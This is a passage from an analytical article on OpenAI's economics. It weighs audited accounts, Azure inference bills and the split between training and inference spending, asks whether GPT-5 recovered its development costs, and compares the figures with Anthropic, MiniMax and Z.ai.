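But only $0.53 billion of Microsoft's charges fell under marketing in 2025, so other suppliers would have had to provide at least $3.4 billion of computing for free users. Microsoft had received nearly all of OpenAI's server spending over the previous three years, according to Holmes and Efrati in *Why Microsoft Let OpenAI Play the Field*. OpenAI had signed large deals with Microsoft's rivals by then, but those companies would have had to start supplying ChatGPT very quickly.

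Direct reporting also counts against the suggestion that the missing inference is in marketing. In April 2026 The Information reported that some AI startups classify part of their inference as marketing, which raises their gross margin without changing their losses. But OpenAI by default counts free users' inference as a cost of goods sold, according to a passage from The Information quoted in a comment by the writer of Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter. The passage describes OpenAI's usual practice in 2026, which may not hold for the audited 2024 accounts. Still, marketing probably contains at most a small part of the missing inference.

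The Azure documents might count all the capacity that Microsoft had labeled as inference, rather than only what was used for it. That would include chips that sat idle or that OpenAI borrowed for research at quiet times. The July estimate certainly counted capacity. If the Azure documents did too, the two would agree, but both would overstate what it cost to answer users' requests.

OpenAI's own figures don't follow the audited categories either. Muppidi reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, but by the audited figures it rose from 28% to 43%. OpenAI also reported spending $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, more than the entire audited cost of revenue. Unless the two sources measure cost differently, at least $0.9 billion of that spending must be under another heading.

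Whether OpenAI covered the cost of serving its users in 2024 therefore depends on which figure is used. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* uses the audited margins to argue that ChatGPT "definitively" earns far more than it costs to serve, even with its free users. That claim is too strong because it assumes that cost of revenue includes all the inference those users required. Zitron had earlier concluded that inference consumed OpenAI's revenue. The Azure inference bill was 2% larger than revenue in 2024, but his conclusion assumes that all of that inference served users, which the 2025 charges from Microsoft make unlikely.

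The notes to the accounts might resolve the question, since notes usually describe what each line contains. Zitron promised more detailed reporting on the documents within a month of the June article, but no breakdown of inference spending from the notes appears to have been published.

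## 2025 and 2026: what the figures say about the economics of scaling

People have drawn opposite conclusions from figures like those in the July estimate. Critics argue that growth cannot make OpenAI profitable, because every additional answer needs more computing and most of what new customers pay goes to inference. Defenders argue that running models is already profitable, and that OpenAI loses money because it is always developing a more expensive successor.

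A hypothetical example illustrates the defenders' argument. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion more than it costs to run over the following year. The model has made a profit of $1 billion. If the company spends $5 billion on the successor during that same year, it still reports a loss of $3 billion.

The July estimate, which has a 4:3 ratio of inference to training spending, supports the critics because inference would have used up roughly all of OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI's ratio for the same year is 2:5, which supports the defenders. OpenAI would have had $1.9 billion of its $3.7 billion in revenue left after spending $1.8 billion on inference, and developing models would have caused the loss.

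Neither ratio can settle the argument, because neither includes revenue. A company that spends $4 billion on inference and $3 billion on training makes a large profit if its revenue is $20 billion, while one that spends $2 billion on inference and $5 billion on training can't cover even its inference costs if its revenue is $1 billion. A ratio for one year also doesn't show how costs change with growth. And if OpenAI can keep its customers only by releasing better models every few months, development is as much a cost of staying in business as inference is.

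### Growth from 2024 to 2025

The audited accounts that Zitron published cover two years, so they show how each cost grew alongside revenue.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8 times |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 times |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 times |
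| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 2.4 times |

These figures seem to support the defenders. Cost of revenue rose by 52 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so gross profit rose from $1.05 billion to $5.57 billion. Research and development spending rose by $11.4 billion, more than twice the increase in gross profit, and this accounts for most of the growth in the loss. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60.

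The picture is less favorable when marketing is included. Cost of revenue and marketing together came to $3.76 billion in 2024 and $13.23 billion in 2025, slightly more than revenue in both years. If much of the marketing expense is the cost of serving free users, growth provided no money for research. OpenAI could cut the expense without turning users away if it is mostly advertising and sales staff.

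The adjusted margin that OpenAI reported to investors fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, while the audited margin rose. OpenAI had aimed for 46%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which cites The Information. Demand had exceeded expectations, and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice.

Both margins can be correct if they subtract different costs. The adjusted margin implies costs of about $2.2 billion in 2024 and $8.8 billion in 2025, which grew faster than revenue. The audited cost of revenue was $0.4 billion higher than that in 2024 but $1.3 billion lower in 2025. If the audited figure includes a 20% revenue share for Microsoft, it can include at most $1.9 billion of inference in 2024 and $4.9 billion in 2025, so about $0.3 billion and then $3.9 billion must appear elsewhere in the accounts. This would make the audited margin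 rise even as inference took a growing share of revenue. The $3.9 billion matches OpenAI's reported spending on free users, but it is still unclear where that spending appears in the accounts.

The adjusted margin reflects the cost of growth better because it covers free users as well as paying ones. It was still positive in 2025 but fell while revenue more than tripled, so larger scale alone did not make inference cheaper relative to sales.

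### Results and forecasts for 2026

Gross margin recovered somewhat in the first quarter of 2026, to 39% from 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the figures for the next two quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
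| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $1.63 |
| Second quarter, adjusted | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.51 |
| Third quarter, adjusted | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

The adjusted losses leave out stock pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the quarter's loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025. But the adjusted loss still grew between the second and third quarters, because costs before stock pay rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

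Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent $8.3 billion on R&D compute and about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, so another tripling would bring the total to about $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI's own forecasts imply nearly the same total. It planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and expected $30 billion of revenue, which would cost about $18 billion to serve at a 39% margin.

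Revenue has since been higher than forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, and if it only stays at that level, the year's total will be near $35 billion.

In OpenAI's forecasts, most future losses come from developing models. The Decoder reports planned training costs of $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, slightly more than OpenAI's expected revenue in each year. Through 2030, training makes up nearly $440 billion of a projected $665 billion for training and running models. OpenAI does not expect to generate cash until 2030. But its plans change quickly. In early 2025 the company expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026, and a year later it expected to burn $25 billion.

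### Why cheaper tokens can mean a larger bill

Running a model of a given quality tends to get cheaper every year, but that may not reduce what a company spends on inference. Suppose a company pays $5 in computing to process a million tokens, and its users go through 200 trillion tokens a year, for an annual bill of $1 billion. If the cost then falls fivefold, to $1 per million tokens, while use rises tenfold, the bill doubles to $2 billion.

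Whether the company is better off depends on what it charges. If it initially charged $10 per million tokens, it took in $2 billion and kept half. If its price also falls fivefold, revenue doubles to $4 billion and the margin stays at 50%. If competition cuts the price tenfold, revenue stays at $2 billion and the margin falls to zero, even though the technology has improved and customers are using ten times as much of it.

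Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest competitor, has also faced this kind of price pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's share-offering documents that price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million in the third quarter of 2026 compared with the second. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts offset a tenth of the gain from higher sales. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively that quarter.

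Usage can rise without any new customers because newer models often generate more tokens for each answer. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it replies, and the company pays for the computing needed to produce them. The cost per question can therefore rise even when the cost per token falls.

### Trading training against inference

Within limits, a company can improve a model's answers by spending more on training or by spending more each time the model answers. Training a small model for longer can make it as good as a larger one, and each answer then costs less. Reasoning models instead use more compute per answer to get better results from the same amount of training.

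The cheapest split between training and inference depends on how much a company can save on inference by spending more on training. If each doubling of a model's training cost halves the lifetime cost of running it, with no loss of quality, then the product of the two costs stays constant and their total is lowest when they are equal. A company that spends $1 billion on training and $9 billion on inference could instead spend $3 billion on each, reducing its total from $10 billion to $6 billion.

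More generally, if 1% more training saves a% of the inference bill, the total is lowest when

T = a × I

If a is 0.5, for example, the company should spend half as much on training as on inference. The two amounts stay comparable unless a is far from 1. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about as much on R&D compute as on inference in 2025.

The rule applies only loosely to yearly spending. It compares training with all the inference a model will ever do, so a company that expects use to multiply should train for next year's demand and devote a larger share of this year's spending to training. R&D compute also includes many experiments that don't make the current model cheaper to run. Most importantly, the rule identifies the cheapest way to reach a given quality, whether or not customers will pay enough to cover the cost, so an even split could be sensible for a very profitable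 company or for one heading for bankruptcy.

### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

A more direct test is to compare what a model earned with what it cost to develop, as Sevilla and colleagues tried to do for GPT-5. According to them, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hold that each model brings in enough to cover its own R&D. That is a much stronger claim than that OpenAI is profitable on inference, which requires only that revenue exceed the cost of running the models.

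OpenAI doesn't report results by model, so the estimate covers everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion, and inference, including for free users, cost about $4 billion. That leaves $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. After staff, marketing and administration costs, the estimated margin was about minus 5%, before R&D and Microsoft's share of revenue.

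OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on R&D in the four months between releasing o3, its previous reasoning model, and launching GPT-5. Gross profit after the launch covered about 40% of that. At the same monthly rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn back the full amount, but it replaced GPT-5 after four. Competition had shortened the model's useful life, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

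On these numbers, OpenAI was profitable on inference, but GPT-5 did not earn enough to cover its development costs. The first result assumes a positive margin, because Sevilla and colleagues calculated inference costs for the whole year from the reported 33% margin, then assigned part of them to GPT-5 in proportion to revenue. If the Azure documents are a better measure, and OpenAI's inference in 2025 cost about $12.3 billion, the same method leaves a gross profit of only about $0.4 billion.

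The evidence for the shortfall on development is stronger. The $5 billion figure comes from an estimate of $15 billion for all of OpenAI's R&D in 2025, but the audited total was $19.18 billion. The same share of the audited total would be about $6.7 billion.

The four-month period is arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that GPT-5 built on, and it assigns GPT-5 the cost of research that will also help its successors. When Sevilla and colleagues extended the period to include GPT-5.2 and its first three months of sales, gross profit rose to around $4 billion, but development costs rose to more than $7 billion.

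OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in a single quarter a year after GPT-5's launch, which fits the argument that the research was an investment in later, larger sales. But if its margin was still 39%, that quarter produced $3.9 billion of gross profit, while OpenAI plans to spend an average of $8 billion a quarter on training in 2026. The gap remains because OpenAI has kept raising what it spends on the next model.

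### Other developers

How long a developer can earn money from a model depends partly on how cheaply competitors can match it. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on finding out what works, and only 9.6% on final training runs. A competitor that can learn from OpenAI's results should be able to skip some of the experiments and devote a larger share to final runs. Epoch AI tested this with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026.

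| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is uncertain. Without them, its share is at least 12.2%. The figures show that OpenAI is not the only company that spends heavily on experiments, but they are weak evidence of how much a follower saves.

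Anthropic offers a closer comparison because it competes with OpenAI at a similar scale. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers. That is at most $3 billion, or 18 cents per dollar of revenue, and development took most of the rest. This split is much closer to Epoch AI's 2:5 for OpenAI than to the July estimate's 4:3.

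Quarterly revenue from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and ratios from the research firm Sacra let us track total computing costs over time.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.01 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
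| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, while its spending on computing grew less than fourfold. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 while also paying to develop its next models. This is the best evidence that revenue can outgrow the costs of both inference and development, at least for a while. In the third quarter, the company lost $567 million, mainly because it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice and recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

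Differences in accounting and customers limit the comparison with OpenAI. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts those sales in full, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so Anthropic's computing costs look lower relative to revenue. About 11,900 large accounts bring in 74% of Anthropic's revenue, while most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI's weaker results may therefore be due as much to its free product as to the cost of its models.

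Anthropic's accounts also complicate the critics' premise that inference costs rise with use. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company usually orders computing 12 to 18 months ahead, much as an airline leases planes before it has sold the seats. Most of the bill in a given quarter is therefore fixed, and an extra customer costs little until the capacity runs out. Profit then depends on how well the company predicted demand, because it pays for idle chips if it orders too much and has to buy at short notice if it orders too little, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026.
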